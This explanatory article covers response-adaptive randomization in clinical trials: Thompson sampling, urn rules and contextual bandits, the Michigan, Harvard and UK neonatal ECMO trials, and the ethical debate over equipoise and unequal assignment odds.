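# Letting adaptive algorithms choose who gets which treatment

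## How does an algorithm come to decide who gets which treatment?

In an experiment that uses response-adaptive randomization, people's odds of getting each treatment change as results come in. The first participants usually face equal odds. An algorithm then records who did well and who did not, and raises the next participant's odds of getting the treatment that looks better. The researchers write the rule for setting the odds before the experiment begins, and a random draw with those odds determines each person's treatment. Statisticians have worked on such rules since 1933, mostly for medical trials, and technology companies now use similar ones to choose what their users see.

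A trial compares two or more treatments, called arms, such as a new drug, the usual care or a dummy pill. The researchers judge the arms by an outcome named in advance, such as whether a patient is alive after a month. An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) must approve the study before it starts. While the study runs, a data monitoring committee of independent experts sees the accumulating results, which the treating doctors usually do not see, and can recommend stopping the study.

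### Why trials leave the choice to chance

If doctors decide who gets a new drug, they may give it to the patients who seem most likely to benefit, and those patients might have done better anyway. For decades the usual remedy was alternation, in which every second patient got the new treatment. Its weakness, according to Matthews's (2026) history of the practice, is that anyone who can see the order of arrival knows what the next patient will get. In a British trial of a serum for pneumonia, doctors put older patients in the comparison group to avoid wasting serum on them. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed that trial in 1933, and for a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948, he drew up a random sequence and insisted on concealing it from the doctors. Most histories date the modern clinical trial from then.

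Hill wanted randomization to stop doctors from steering patients toward particular treatments. Ronald Fisher, who had developed the theory of randomization for crop experiments in the 1920s, had a broader reason. Patients differ in ways that affect their recovery and that nobody has thought to measure. Random assignment makes those differences equally likely to fall in any arm. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce. Most trials use fixed randomization, in which the odds stay the same throughout. An adaptive rule still assigns patients at random but changes the odds as results come in, and much of the technical dispute about these rules concerns how much of Hill's and Fisher's protection remains.

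### Learning against treating

The case for skewing random assignment toward the treatment that is doing better starts with an uncomfortable feature of ordinary trials. Halfway through, one treatment may already look worse, but half of the new patients still receive it, because a firm answer about which treatment is better needs enough people on both. The Belmont Report, the 1979 US document on research ethics, distinguishes medical practice, which aims at the good of a particular patient, from research, which aims at general knowledge. Donald Berry, a statistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas who has spent his career designing trials that try to do both, calls that division outdated in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025) and argues that a trial can serve both aims at once.

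The mathematical version of the conflict is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payoffs and can learn about each one only by paying to play it. Berry works through a case small enough to follow by hand. Four patients arrive one after another, and the doctors give each of them treatment A or B and learn the result before the next patient arrives. Nobody knows anything about either treatment at the start, so the best guess for each is a recovery rate of one half.

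Suppose the first patient gets A and recovers. The best guess for A rises to two thirds, so the second patient should get A as well. If the second patient does not recover, the best guess for A falls back to one half, the same as for B, which nobody has tried. The two treatments then look equally good for the third patient, but the choice affects the fourth. If the third patient gets B, the doctors learn something about an untested treatment, and the fourth patient's expected chance of recovery is 7/12, or about 58 percent. If the third patient gets A again, it is 55 percent. The best plan therefore gives B to the third patient.

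Averaged over all four patients, the best plan gives an expected recovery rate of 5/9, against 1/2 for any plan that ignores the results. With 100 patients, the rate is about 65 percent. The maximum is two thirds, the rate a doctor would achieve by knowing the better treatment from the start. In this example, the third patient loses nothing by trying B. But when many patients are still to come, the best plan will sometimes give a patient the treatment that currently looks slightly worse, because few people have tried it and the result could improve the choices for later patients.

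### Thompson's rule

The best plan is deterministic, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a trial and not only good care. Unless two treatments are exactly tied, it determines the next assignment, so the trial loses the protection that Hill and Fisher got from randomization. The plan is also hard to compute and harder to explain. Berry told Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), in *Celebrating 70*, that when he moved to MD Anderson in 1999 he wanted some randomization in his bandit designs, so he went back to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson.

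Thompson wanted to save people "otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". He imagined that doctors had tried two treatments on a small number of patients each, and he used the results to calculate the probability that one treatment was better than the other. He proposed letting that probability "fix the fraction of such individuals" who would get that treatment until more evidence came in. He granted that the scheme was not the best possible and, as Berry points out in the interview, he did not quite say that the assignment should be random. Modern Thompson sampling does assign each new patient at random, and each treatment's chance of being chosen is the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.

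Suppose six patients have been treated so far. Three had treatment A, and two of them recovered. Three had treatment B, and one recovered.

The calculation starts with a prior, which is how likely each possible recovery rate is judged to be before any patient takes part. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Bayes's rule then gives more weight to the rates that fit the results better. The updated curve, called the posterior, is Beta(recoveries + 1, failures + 1). For A it is Beta(3,2), with an average of 60 percent, and for B it is Beta(2,3), with an average of 40 percent. Both curves are wide and overlap a great deal because only three patients have received each treatment.

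What the algorithm needs is the probability that A's true rate is higher than B's. Thompson found an exact formula for it, which Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, set out in modern notation. Write r for recoveries, s for failures and n for patients on each arm, and C(m, j) for the number of ways to choose j things out of m. The probability is the sum, for k running from 0 to r_A, of

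C(r_A + r_B − k, r_B) × C(s_A + s_B + 1 + k, s_B),

divided by C(n_A + n_B + 2, n_B + 1). With these six patients, k takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the sum comes to

(3 × 6 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 15) / 70 = (18 + 20 + 15) / 70 = 53/70, or about 0.76.

The seventh patient therefore has a 76 percent chance of getting A and a 24 percent chance of getting B. In practice, the computer can assign the treatment without the formula. It draws one recovery rate at random from A's curve and one from B's, and assigns the treatment with the higher draw. This picks A 53 times in 70 on average, which is the same 76 percent, and it works just as well with ten treatments or more complicated outcomes.

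Then the cycle repeats. If the seventh patient gets A and recovers, the chance that the eighth gets A rises to 5/6, or 83 percent. If the seventh gets A and does not recover, it falls to 9/14, or 64 percent.

Very little evidence moved the odds from even to three to one. If one of A's two recoveries had gone the other way, the arms would have tied and the odds would still be even. Two identical treatments that each cured half of all patients would differ by at least one recovery in 11 out of 16 such comparisons. The 76 percent is calculated correctly, but it rests on the uniform prior, which Sokolova and colleagues argue describes medicine poorly. Under that prior, very large differences between treatments are quite likely, whereas the drugs that reach late-stage trials typically improve outcomes by a few percentage points. A prior that reflected this would have kept the odds close to even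 after six patients.

Designers usually soften the rule for this reason. One method is a burn-in, an opening period of equal assignment. Another, which Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed in 2007, raises each arm's probability to a power c and rescales the results to add up to one. Setting c to 1 gives Thompson sampling, and setting it to 0 gives equal probabilities. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023), Thall and Wathen suggested setting c either to a constant 1/2 or to i/(2n) for patient i out of n, which grows during the trial. In the example, c = 1/2 lowers the seventh patient's chance of getting A from 76 to 64 percent. The growing value, in a trial of 200 people, lowers it to 50.5 percent. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) gets a similar effect within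 the Bayesian calculation by giving some prior probability to the possibility that the treatments do not differ.

Regardless of the damping, the algorithm calculates the odds using only the outcome that the researchers chose. If they count the wrong thing as a recovery, the odds shift just as smoothly towards the wrong treatment.

### Balls in an urn

Other rules need no prior or probability curves. In 1969 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed the play-the-winner rule, which gives the next patient the same treatment if the last patient did well and the other treatment if not. A doctor who knows how the last patient fared can predict the next assignment as easily as under alternation.

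L. J. Wei and S. Durham put chance back in 1978 with the randomized play-the-winner rule, which *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* sets out as follows:

1. Put one ball for each treatment in an urn.
2. When a patient arrives, draw a ball at random, give that treatment, and return the ball.
3. If the patient does well, add another ball of the same treatment. If not, add a ball of the other treatment.
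4. Repeat for the next patient.

The first patient's result changes the second patient's odds from even to 2/3 against 1/3. After the six patients in the example, the urn holds five balls for A (the original, two for A's recoveries and two for B's failures) and three for B. The seventh patient would therefore have a 5/8, or 62.5 percent, chance of getting A, which is lower than under Thompson sampling on the same data. Each result adds one ball, so early results change the odds much more than later ones. A trial of life support for newborns in the 1980s made this rule famous and, among many statisticians, notorious.

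### Taking the person into account

All of these rules treat patients as interchangeable. A contextual bandit instead uses information such as the patient's age, a genetic marker or the time of day to estimate, before each assignment, which arm is best for someone like that.

Suppose three of the same six patients were under 60 and three were older. Among the younger patients, both of those on A recovered and the one on B did not. Among the older patients, the one on A did not recover, and one of the two on B did. The totals are still two of three on A and one of three on B. If the algorithm runs Thompson sampling separately in each group, a new younger patient has a 90 percent chance of getting A, and a new older patient has a 30 percent chance. For older people, the algorithm now favors B instead of A, based on only three patients. Real systems reduce this problem with a statistical model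 that shares information between the groups, but the more finely an algorithm sorts people, the fewer results it has for each kind of person.

Clinical statisticians call designs of this sort covariate-adjusted response-adaptive randomization. Two cancer trials, BATTLE and I-SPY 2, did something close to it. Robertson and colleagues describe both as setting a patient's odds of getting each treatment according to the biological markers of the patient's tumour.

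Researchers mostly compare bandit algorithms by their regret, the expected shortfall from always giving the better treatment. Wang and Pullman (2001), in *Play-the-Winner Rule and Adaptive Designs of Clinical Trials*, measure regret in successes lost. Suppose 45 percent of patients recover on one arm and 30 percent on the other. Each patient put on the worse arm then reduces the expected number of recoveries by 0.15. A trial that splits 200 patients equally has a regret of 15 recoveries, while an algorithm that puts only 60 of them on the worse arm has a regret of 9. Over a very long run, Thompson sampling's regret is about as low as any method can achieve, but in a trial of ordinary size, a plan like the one in the four-patient example does better.

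Regret counts only the people inside the experiment, which limits its use in medicine. In the 1960s Francis Anscombe and Theodore Colton each suggested counting everyone who will ever have the disease. The best design then depends on how common the disease is. Berry contrasts coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 Americans a year, with Tay–Sachs disease, which affects fewer than 50 US newborns a year. Nearly everyone who stands to benefit from a coronary artery disease trial is outside it, so a large, informative trial that splits patients equally between treatments is close to ideal. A Tay–Sachs trial may include most of the people who have the disease.

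An algorithm designed only to minimize regret need not keep testing an arm once it looks clearly worse. Response-adaptive randomization, as trial statisticians understand it, does keep testing such arms. Robertson and colleagues define it as randomization in which a patient's odds depend on both earlier assignments and earlier outcomes, and no arm's probability ever reaches zero. Baldi Antognini, Frieri and Zagoraiou (2026), in *A General Theory of Nonparametric Response-Adaptive Randomization*, also require every arm to keep a lasting share of participants, so that researchers can still draw conclusions about all the arms at the end. They note that not every such design aims to favour the patients in the trial, since some shift the odds only to make the final estimates more precise.

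### What makes a trial adaptive

People often use "adaptive trial" as if it meant response-adaptive randomization, and some use it for any trial that changes along the way. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, found both uses among statisticians, ethicists and regulators at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge, and they propose stricter definitions. An adaptive design element is a change to some aspect of a trial that the researchers specify in advance, that the trial's own data trigger, and that the planned analysis accounts for. A fixed design element is a feature that the researchers set at the start and do not change. A trial is adaptive if it has at least one adaptive element.

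On this definition, response-adaptive randomization is one adaptation among several, and a trial can be adaptive even if every patient has an equal chance of getting each treatment. The breast cancer trial CALGB 49907 stopped recruiting at 633 patients instead of 1,800 under a preset rule. I-SPY 2 tested many drugs side by side and moved the promising ones, nine of 23 arms, on to larger trials. Other trials recalculate their size partway through, based on how much patients' results have varied.

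Unplanned changes fall outside the definition. If investigators switch the outcome or close an arm because of something they noticed in the data, Baas and colleagues call it an ad hoc alteration, which an oversight committee typically has to assess after the fact. Part of their point is that an ethics committee can examine a preset rule before anyone enrols, and a data monitoring committee can check the trial against it. In a fixed design, the monitoring committee has no such rule for deciding when a treatment has been shown to work, and must use its own judgment.

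A preset rule can act only on results that arrive in time. If the outcome is survival after five years, nearly everyone will have enrolled before the first results come in, and the odds will never move. Adaptive assignment therefore suits quick outcomes, which helps to explain where such algorithms now make choices about people:

- Drug trials use them in cancer and in intensive care. REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, had adaptive odds built in before 2020, and its investigators then turned it to COVID-19.
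- Health apps use contextual bandits to choose whether and when to send someone a prompt, for example to take a walk.
- Social programmes use them to shift applicants towards whichever form of help, such as job-search support, seems to be working.
- Online products use them to choose which advertisement or version of a page a visitor sees. Sokolova and colleagues date the technology industry's rediscovery of Thompson sampling to the 2000s.

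## What happened when newborns were assigned to life support this way?

Doctors at the University of Michigan were the first to use the randomized play-the-winner rule on patients, in a trial of newborns whose lungs had failed. The trial compared ordinary intensive care with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which uses a simplified heart-lung machine. A pump draws blood from a large vein in the baby's neck, passes it across a membrane that adds oxygen, warms it and sends it back, so the lungs can rest for a few days. The procedure is invasive, and many doctors worried that it would cause bleeding in the brain.

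Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, explain why they preferred an urn to equal odds. They would know each baby's result within days, so they could update the odds as the trial went on. They also had reason to think that ECMO worked, because 28 of the 40 dying babies over two kilograms whom three hospitals had already treated with it had lived. They were reluctant to "withhold a lifesaving treatment from alternate patients" for the sake of a conventional design.

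The doctors admitted only babies they judged to have at least an 80 percent chance of dying despite the best ordinary care. Between October 1982 and April 1984, 14 babies over two kilograms met the criteria. They ruled out ECMO for two of the babies, both of whom died, and the other 12 entered the trial.

### Twelve babies and one urn

The urn started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. The university's biostatisticians made the draws and supplied the results in sealed envelopes, knowing the treatments only as A and B.

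1. The first baby had even odds, got ECMO and lived. That added an ECMO ball.
2. The second baby had a 2/3 chance of ECMO but drew conventional care, and died at 13 days old. A death on conventional care also adds an ECMO ball, so the urn now held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball.
3. The third baby had a 3/4 chance of ECMO, got it and lived.

Every later baby also got ECMO and lived. Each result therefore added an ECMO ball, and the urn never held more than the one conventional ball it started with. Baby number n had an n/(n+1) chance of getting ECMO, or 10/11 for the tenth.

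Under the protocol, the doctors were to stop drawing once ten balls of one kind had been added to the urn, and to give everyone the better treatment from then on. The tenth baby's survival brought the count to ten, and the doctors then gave ECMO to two more babies without drawing. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived, and the one baby on conventional care died. The abstract of the Michigan paper describes all 11 as randomly chosen for ECMO, but the paper's account of the stopping rule supports only nine. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, also counts nine. Truog's lecture slides, *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials*, give a total of ten ECMO babies instead of 11.

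A treatment counted as a success in the urn if the baby survived to leave hospital. Three of the 11 survivors died later, one of them at 18 months, after a brain haemorrhage during ECMO. At least four others showed developmental delay or mild neurological problems.

The trial's single control baby was unsurprising. If every baby on ECMO lived and every baby on conventional care died, ten draws from this urn would produce one control baby or none about 36 percent of the time. Starting with three balls of each kind would have cut that to about 13 percent, and Bartlett and colleagues later conceded that two or three pairs of balls would have been better. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior would have favored ECMO even more strongly. After the same ten results, it would have given the next baby a 98 percent chance of ECMO, compared with 92 percent (11/12) from the urn.

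### One death, several verdicts

Bartlett and colleagues wrote that their study "proves that ECMO improves survival". Many specialists disagreed. Paneth and Wallenstein, quoted in Hardwick (1989), *Comment*, replied in 1985 that the data could not convince practitioners as a randomized trial is meant to. The result depended on the trial's only death, that of a baby who, according to several critics, was also the sickest in the study. Another hospital had meanwhile reported that all 15 babies with a similar condition survived on a modified form of ordinary ventilation.

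Statisticians disagreed about how strong the evidence was. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good. If ECMO made no difference, the chance that the only baby to die among the 12 would be the only control is 1/12, or 0.083. This calculation leaves out the urn's changing odds. L. J. Wei, who helped invent the rule, included them and got 0.051, according to Ware.

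James Ware, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Michael Epstein gave a harsher figure, 50 percent. The Michigan rule always picked a winner, so if the two treatments were equally good, it would pick the new one half the time. Donald Berry, then at the University of Minnesota, objected in *Comment* (1989) that this figure would have been the same whatever had happened to the babies.

Bartlett and colleagues did their own calculation, which left out the control baby. Eight more babies got ECMO after the trial and lived, making 19 survivors in a row. From these 19 cases they estimated, with 99 percent confidence, that the survival rate on ECMO was at least 78.5 percent. They compared that rate with a survival rate of 20 percent or less among earlier patients, but Ware complains that they never published the data on those patients.

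Statisticians disagreed about whether the method of assignment matters once the results are in. Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990) analyzed the Michigan data in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules* and concluded that analysts should not ignore the design. Berry, a Bayesian, held that only the observed results should count, together with whatever else is known about the disease. Neither approach could make up for the shortage of control babies.

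### Four deaths at Harvard

Ware and his medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals decided that the Michigan results did not justify routine use of ECMO. They studied babies with severe persistent pulmonary hypertension, in which too little blood flows through the lungs. In their own records for 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 such babies had died. They shared the Michigan team's worry that a new trial might quickly show a large difference while half the babies were still getting the worse treatment.

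Their compromise was to change the odds only once. Doctors would assign babies to the two treatments in balanced blocks of four until four babies had died on one treatment. Every later baby would get the other treatment, until that treatment also had four deaths or enough survivors to show that it was better. Ware chose four because a limit of three gave only a 55 percent chance of detecting the difference he expected, while four gave 77 percent and five gave 84 percent.

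The trial began in February 1986. The fourth death among the ten babies on conventional care came with the 19th baby in the trial. None of the nine on ECMO had died. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and one died. The doctors who recruited the babies were not told at first that randomization had stopped, but they soon noticed that every baby was getting ECMO. Hill's concealed random sequences were meant to keep recruiting doctors from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. The 20 babies in this second phase were older at entry than the first 19 and more often came from other hospitals. Ware argues that this change, if anything, made ECMO look worse.

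Ware notes the irony that an ordinary trial designed to detect the same difference would have needed only ten babies on each treatment. It would have ended with the 20th baby, who got ECMO and lived, and given a one-sided p-value of 0.043. He had rejected that design because he feared that eight or more of the ten babies on conventional care would die.

### Parents who were not asked

Both trials used randomized consent, a scheme Zelen published in 1979, in which each baby was assigned a treatment before doctors sought consent. If a baby was assigned to ECMO, the doctors explained the treatment and asked the parents for permission. For babies assigned to conventional care, the doctors carried on as before without asking the parents. The parents of the Michigan baby who died, and of the four who died on conventional care at Harvard, were not asked to agree to a trial.

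Bartlett and colleagues argued that only the new treatment required consent, and that asking before treatment was assigned would burden distraught families with a choice they could not fully understand. If the baby died, the parents might blame themselves for choosing wrongly. Ware added that the ordinary procedure would mean asking parents to approve frightening surgery that their baby might not get.

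The scheme can also bias the results. In their Cochrane review, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002) note that a doctor who has already seen the assignment may choose not to approach a particular family, and that parents decide knowing which treatment is on offer. Either can make the groups differ in ways that randomization was supposed to prevent. All the Michigan parents agreed to ECMO, and the Harvard team reported dropping nobody after the draw, so there is no sign that this happened.

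The ethical objection was more serious. In *Comment* (1989), Richard Royall, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins, asked why, even after the babies had been assigned, nobody told parents in the control group that a promising alternative existed, that their baby had been denied it at random, and that they could refuse to take part. Berry made the same objection, writing that here "what people don't know hurts them a lot".

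Ware replied in *Rejoinder* (1989) that the scheme had not denied ECMO to anyone. The Harvard doctors had decided not to use it outside the trial, even as a last resort, so telling the control parents about it would have caused distress without giving them an option. He granted that not telling them was compassionate but inconsistent with openness. The doctors who ran the trial had themselves made ECMO unavailable outside it, which weakens his defense. Parents who knew about it could also have asked whether another hospital would take their baby, though Harvard's hospitals were the only ones in New England that offered it.

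Two review boards had approved the scheme. According to Truog, who teaches medical ethics at Harvard, the federal research ethics office later reprimanded the hospital, and the office's director said that the board had "made decisions that rightfully belonged to the parents". Truog thinks the scheme would probably be unacceptable today, partly because public trust would suffer if the parents of a baby who died in the control group found out later.

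### Too late to start, or too soon to stop

The journal *Statistical Science* printed Ware's paper in 1989 with replies from other statisticians. Berry thought the trial should never have taken place. He argued that the investigators expected more babies to die on conventional care and so should not have assigned any to it. When ethics and science conflict, he wrote, "Ethical concerns win." He would have told the parents everything, let them choose, and compared the results with records of earlier patients. He pooled Harvard's own records with its trial, leaving out the babies who got conventional care in the trial, and counted 11 deaths among 13 babies on conventional care and one among 29 on ECMO. He called randomized trials inherently unethical for life-threatening conditions, though a decade later he used randomization in his own designs at MD Anderson.

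Royall reached the same conclusion using Ware's method. To justify stopping after 19 babies, Ware had calculated an 89 percent probability that ECMO was better and a 1 percent probability that it was worse. Royall applied the same formula to the ten babies the Michigan team had randomized and got 90 percent and 1 percent. He argued that if such probabilities made it wrong to continue randomizing, it had already been wrong to start.

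Ware answered that treatment for hundreds or thousands of future babies should not rest on "such scanty evidence". Royall does point out an inconsistency in Ware's position, but the fault may lie in the formula and not in the decision to run the trial. This version of the formula assumes that the survival rate on conventional care could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If nine out of nine babies survive on ECMO, it gives a 73 percent probability that ECMO is better, even with no control babies. Ware's other version, which includes Harvard's past death rate, gives much higher probabilities, but most of the evidence then comes from the old records.

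Colin Begg, of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center in New York, made the opposite complaint in *Comment* (Begg, 1989), arguing that the Harvard trial had stopped randomizing too soon. The usual two-sided test on the 19 randomized babies gave a p-value of 0.09. It would have been 0.21 if one more baby on conventional care had lived, and 0.31 if one baby on ECMO had died. The 20 extra babies on ECMO added little, because the trial had too few controls. Begg admitted that he would choose ECMO for his own child, even on much weaker evidence, but he thought that if everyone could choose that way, medicine would lose the means of finding out what works.

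Other replies fell in between. Lin and Wei (1989), in *Comment*, reanalysed all 39 babies, allowing for the design, and found that ECMO's advantage could be as small as 3.5 percentage points, which was barely significant. Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, proposed that randomizing is acceptable as long as a cautious, reasonable skeptic would not state a preference. They left the investigators and their advisers to decide what such a skeptic would believe.

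Ware disclosed that the question had also come up during the trial. When ten babies had entered the second phase, his team asked two neonatal specialists and two biostatisticians to review the trial. All four advised resuming randomization because deaths were still few and nobody knew the long-term effects of ECMO, but the team declined.

### The British trial

Doctors in the United States quickly adopted ECMO for newborns anyway. According to *Our study 20 years on* (Macrae and Field, 2016), the poor quality of the two American trials held back its spread elsewhere. British doctors then ran a trial in which the odds of being assigned to each treatment stayed equal throughout. Between 1993 and 1995 they enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals and randomly assigned them either to stay at their current hospital or to go to one of five specialist centres for ECMO.

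The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group (1996), in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, reported that 30 of the 93 babies in the ECMO group died, compared with 54 of the 92 on conventional care (p = 0.0005). The true reduction in the risk of death was probably between 23 and 61 percent. The organizers stopped recruiting early, in November 1995, on the advice of an independent data monitoring committee. Elbourne and colleagues caution that trials stopped early for success tend to exaggerate the benefit somewhat.

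The British trial also had enough survivors in both groups to show that ECMO did not merely replace deaths with severe disability. Cochrane's *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, the later version of that review, reports that the combined risk of death or severe disability was still 36 percent lower in the ECMO group at age seven. The Michigan trial had no survivors in its control group, and the Harvard trial had six.

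| Trial | Assignment | Deaths on conventional care | Deaths on ECMO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1982–84 | Urn for ten babies, then ECMO for two | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 | 0.051 or 0.083, one-sided |
| Harvard, 1986–88 | Equal until four deaths, then ECMO for all | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9, then 1 of 20 | 0.09, two-sided, first 19 babies |
| UK, 1993–95 | Equal throughout | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 | 0.0005 |

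The death counts in the British and Harvard trials are not directly comparable. Nearly a fifth of the British babies had a hole in the diaphragm, a condition that the Harvard trial excluded and that killed most of the babies who had it. Many of the British babies also had to travel far to a specialist centre, and 16 percent of the British ECMO group never went on the machine.

Berry and Royall were right that ECMO was better, but the old records they relied on overstated the difference. Harvard's planners expected 20 percent of babies to survive on conventional care and 80 percent on ECMO, a gap of 60 points. In the British trial, 41 percent survived on conventional care and 68 percent on ECMO, a gap of 27 points.

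The British trial produced the strongest evidence, but if its babies on conventional care had died at the same rate as those in the ECMO group, about 24 fewer would have died. This comparison assumes that every baby could have had ECMO. At Harvard, switching to ECMO saved lives within the trial. If the doctors had kept assigning babies equally, about ten of the next 20 would have had conventional care, and at the first phase's death rate about four of those ten would have died.

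The Michigan trial gave only one baby conventional care, which turned out to be the worse treatment, and that baby died. But Ware's team cited the lack of controls as a reason for running another trial, and the British team, in a passage that Truog quotes, said that the adaptive designs of the American trials might have introduced bias. More than 100 more babies received conventional care in those two later trials. Bartlett's supporters can fairly answer that the critics' standard of proof caused this. *The Story of ECMO* (2024), a retrospective in the journal *Anesthesiology*, still calls the Michigan study "the critical clinical trial".

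## Is it ethical to keep randomizing once the results lean one way?

Royall and Ware considered the same babies and similar probabilities, but they disagreed about whether enough doubt remained to justify another random assignment. Research ethicists call the doubt that makes randomizing acceptable "equipoise". The word has two common meanings, and whether a writer considers response-adaptive randomization ethical depends largely on which one they use.

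### Whose doubt counts

Charles Fried introduced the idea of equipoise in 1974, defining it by the individual investigator's uncertainty. A doctor who doesn't know whether A or B is better does not knowingly harm the patient by letting chance decide. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman called this theoretical equipoise and warned in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that it raised "nearly insuperable obstacles" to starting or finishing a controlled trial. He proposed clinical equipoise instead, which exists while there is "honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians" about which treatment is better. Individual doctors may then have firm preferences, as long as equally well-informed colleagues have different ones.

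In the six-patient example, two of three patients recovered on A and one of three on B. A doctor who began with no opinion now puts the probability that A is better at 76 percent. Another doctor might have treated four patients with B before the trial and seen all four recover. By the same arithmetic, that doctor would have started out 83 percent sure that B was better and would still be 59 percent sure after the six results. Both doctors know the trial data and have reasoned correctly, but they would prescribe different treatments. Though neither is in theoretical equipoise, their profession is in clinical equipoise, and a trial that settled the matter would help the patients of whichever doctor is wrong.

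Theoretical equipoise requires investigators to be undecided about which treatment is better. Adaptive trials fail this test almost at once, because the odds change only when the results begin to favor one arm, and an investigator who knows those results is no longer undecided. But the results of a trial with fixed odds start to lean just as early. If its doctors remain undecided, it is only because they haven't seen the data, and it is hard to see why that should reassure the patient who gets the worse treatment.

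London (2018), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, finds three faults in theoretical equipoise, the standard that requires investigators to be undecided between the treatments. First, it forbids trials where they are most useful. Many doctors were convinced that high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants was the superior treatment for advanced breast cancer, while others thought it more likely to do harm, so the standard would have blocked any trial. Second, it ends trials too soon, because early results shift an investigator's beliefs long before they change anyone else's practice. Third, it permits trials that nobody needs, because doctors with solid evidence that two treatments are equally good are also perfectly balanced between them. Even so, Bothwell and Kesselheim (2017), in *The Real-World Ethics of Adaptive-Design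 Clinical Trials*, observe that ethical arguments about adaptive trials tend to focus on theoretical equipoise.

### The objection to unequal odds

Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher, set out the fullest version of the objection in 2015. With London's reconstruction of the reasoning filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A trial starts with even odds because nobody knows which treatment is better.
2. Early results favor A, and the rule raises the odds of getting A.
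3. The only reason for raising them is that A now looks better. Supporters of the method say so themselves and present it as the main advantage.
4. The trial nevertheless goes on giving B to some patients, despite what Saxman calls an "increasing statistical probability that it will prove to be inferior".
5. It is wrong to give people a treatment that one has reason to think worse when a better one is available. Doing it to fewer people, or with a lower probability, does not make it right.

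London illustrates the last step with a doctor who judges that A is 70 percent likely to be the better treatment for a patient. If it would be wrong for the doctor to give the patient B, it would also be wrong to choose the treatment at random with a 30 percent chance of B.

In 1989, Colin Begg complained that the Harvard ECMO team had stopped randomizing too soon. He returned to the subject in 2026, in a commentary on an article by Baas and colleagues about adaptive and fixed designs. *Rejoinder*, the reply by Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), quotes him as calling response-adaptive randomization "explicitly unethical" and attributes to him the view that equipoise means perfect 50/50 uncertainty across the medical community. This is his opponents' account of his reasons. He can hardly have believed that every doctor must be undecided, because he wanted more randomization in 1989 even though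 he preferred ECMO himself. He seems to object to tilting the odds of assignment toward one treatment.

### London's five principles

London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who also signed the rejoinder, starts from ordinary medical practice. Suppose some experts prefer treatment A, others prefer B and others prefer C, and all are competent and know the evidence. A patient may get any of the three, depending on which doctor is available, and nobody thinks the doctor has done wrong. London calls a treatment admissible for a patient if at least one informed community of experts would recommend it for that patient. If a doctor may simply give a patient B, a trial may assign B with a probability of one half, or one tenth.

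London reconstructs the critics' case as a charge that adaptive odds cannot satisfy five principles together, and replies to each:

- Social value. Research is justified only if it promises information that would improve care. If a trial had to stop as soon as its results leaned one way, it would rarely produce any. London replies that a trial has an obvious use while informed experts still disagree, because its results can bring some of them to change what they prescribe.
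- Concern for welfare. Nobody may knowingly give a person a treatment that is "known or credibly believed" to be worse than another available one. Critics say that the tilted odds amount to such a belief. London replies that every participant still gets the treatment that some informed experts regard as the best for that person.
- Equal regard. Researchers must show the same care for everyone in a similar position, and may not show some participants less in order to advance science or help others. Saxman complained that early patients carry more of the risk than late ones, and London adds that adaptive odds seem to favor the people on the winning arm over those on the losing one. The reply is that patients on the losing arm receive as much concern as a doctor who believed in that treatment would have shown them.
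- No impermissible gambles. If it is wrong to give someone a treatment outright, it is wrong to include it in a draw at any positive probability. London accepts this without reservation and denies that it applies, because doctors may give each treatment in the trial outright.
- Rational expectation. If one design gives a participant a better chance of getting what turns out to be the superior treatment, it is rational for the participant to prefer that design. This is the supporters' own principle, and critics say that a trial can honor it only by breaking the others. London asks what would happen if the trial stopped at the first lean. Some doctors would switch to A, others would go on prescribing B and C, and nobody would learn anything from their patients. If the trial continues with tilted odds, patients still receive all three treatments, but A becomes more common and the evidence accumulates.

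The replies on welfare and gambles are convincing as long as every arm is a treatment that informed doctors would choose. The reply on equal regard is less complete. It guarantees everyone a minimum standard of care, but doesn't answer the part of Saxman's complaint that patients above that minimum face different odds depending on when they enrol.

London also interprets a trial's odds by imagining an ideal health system in which experts disagree about which treatment is better. They revise their opinions as evidence comes in, at different speeds because they started from different beliefs, and the group that favors the losing treatment shrinks. The trial's odds of assigning each treatment represent the chance that a patient who met one of these doctors at random would meet one who favors it. On this view the odds don't describe any one person's beliefs, so uneven odds don't show that any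 one person has lost equipoise.

Existing algorithms don't really represent the range of opinion among doctors. Thompson sampling calculates its odds from one prior, as a single doctor would, and the urn method sets them only from the count of balls. London accepts that designers should make sure the odds reflect both the enthusiasts and the sceptics in the profession. The argument that the odds are permissible doesn't require them to reflect professional opinion, only that every arm is admissible.

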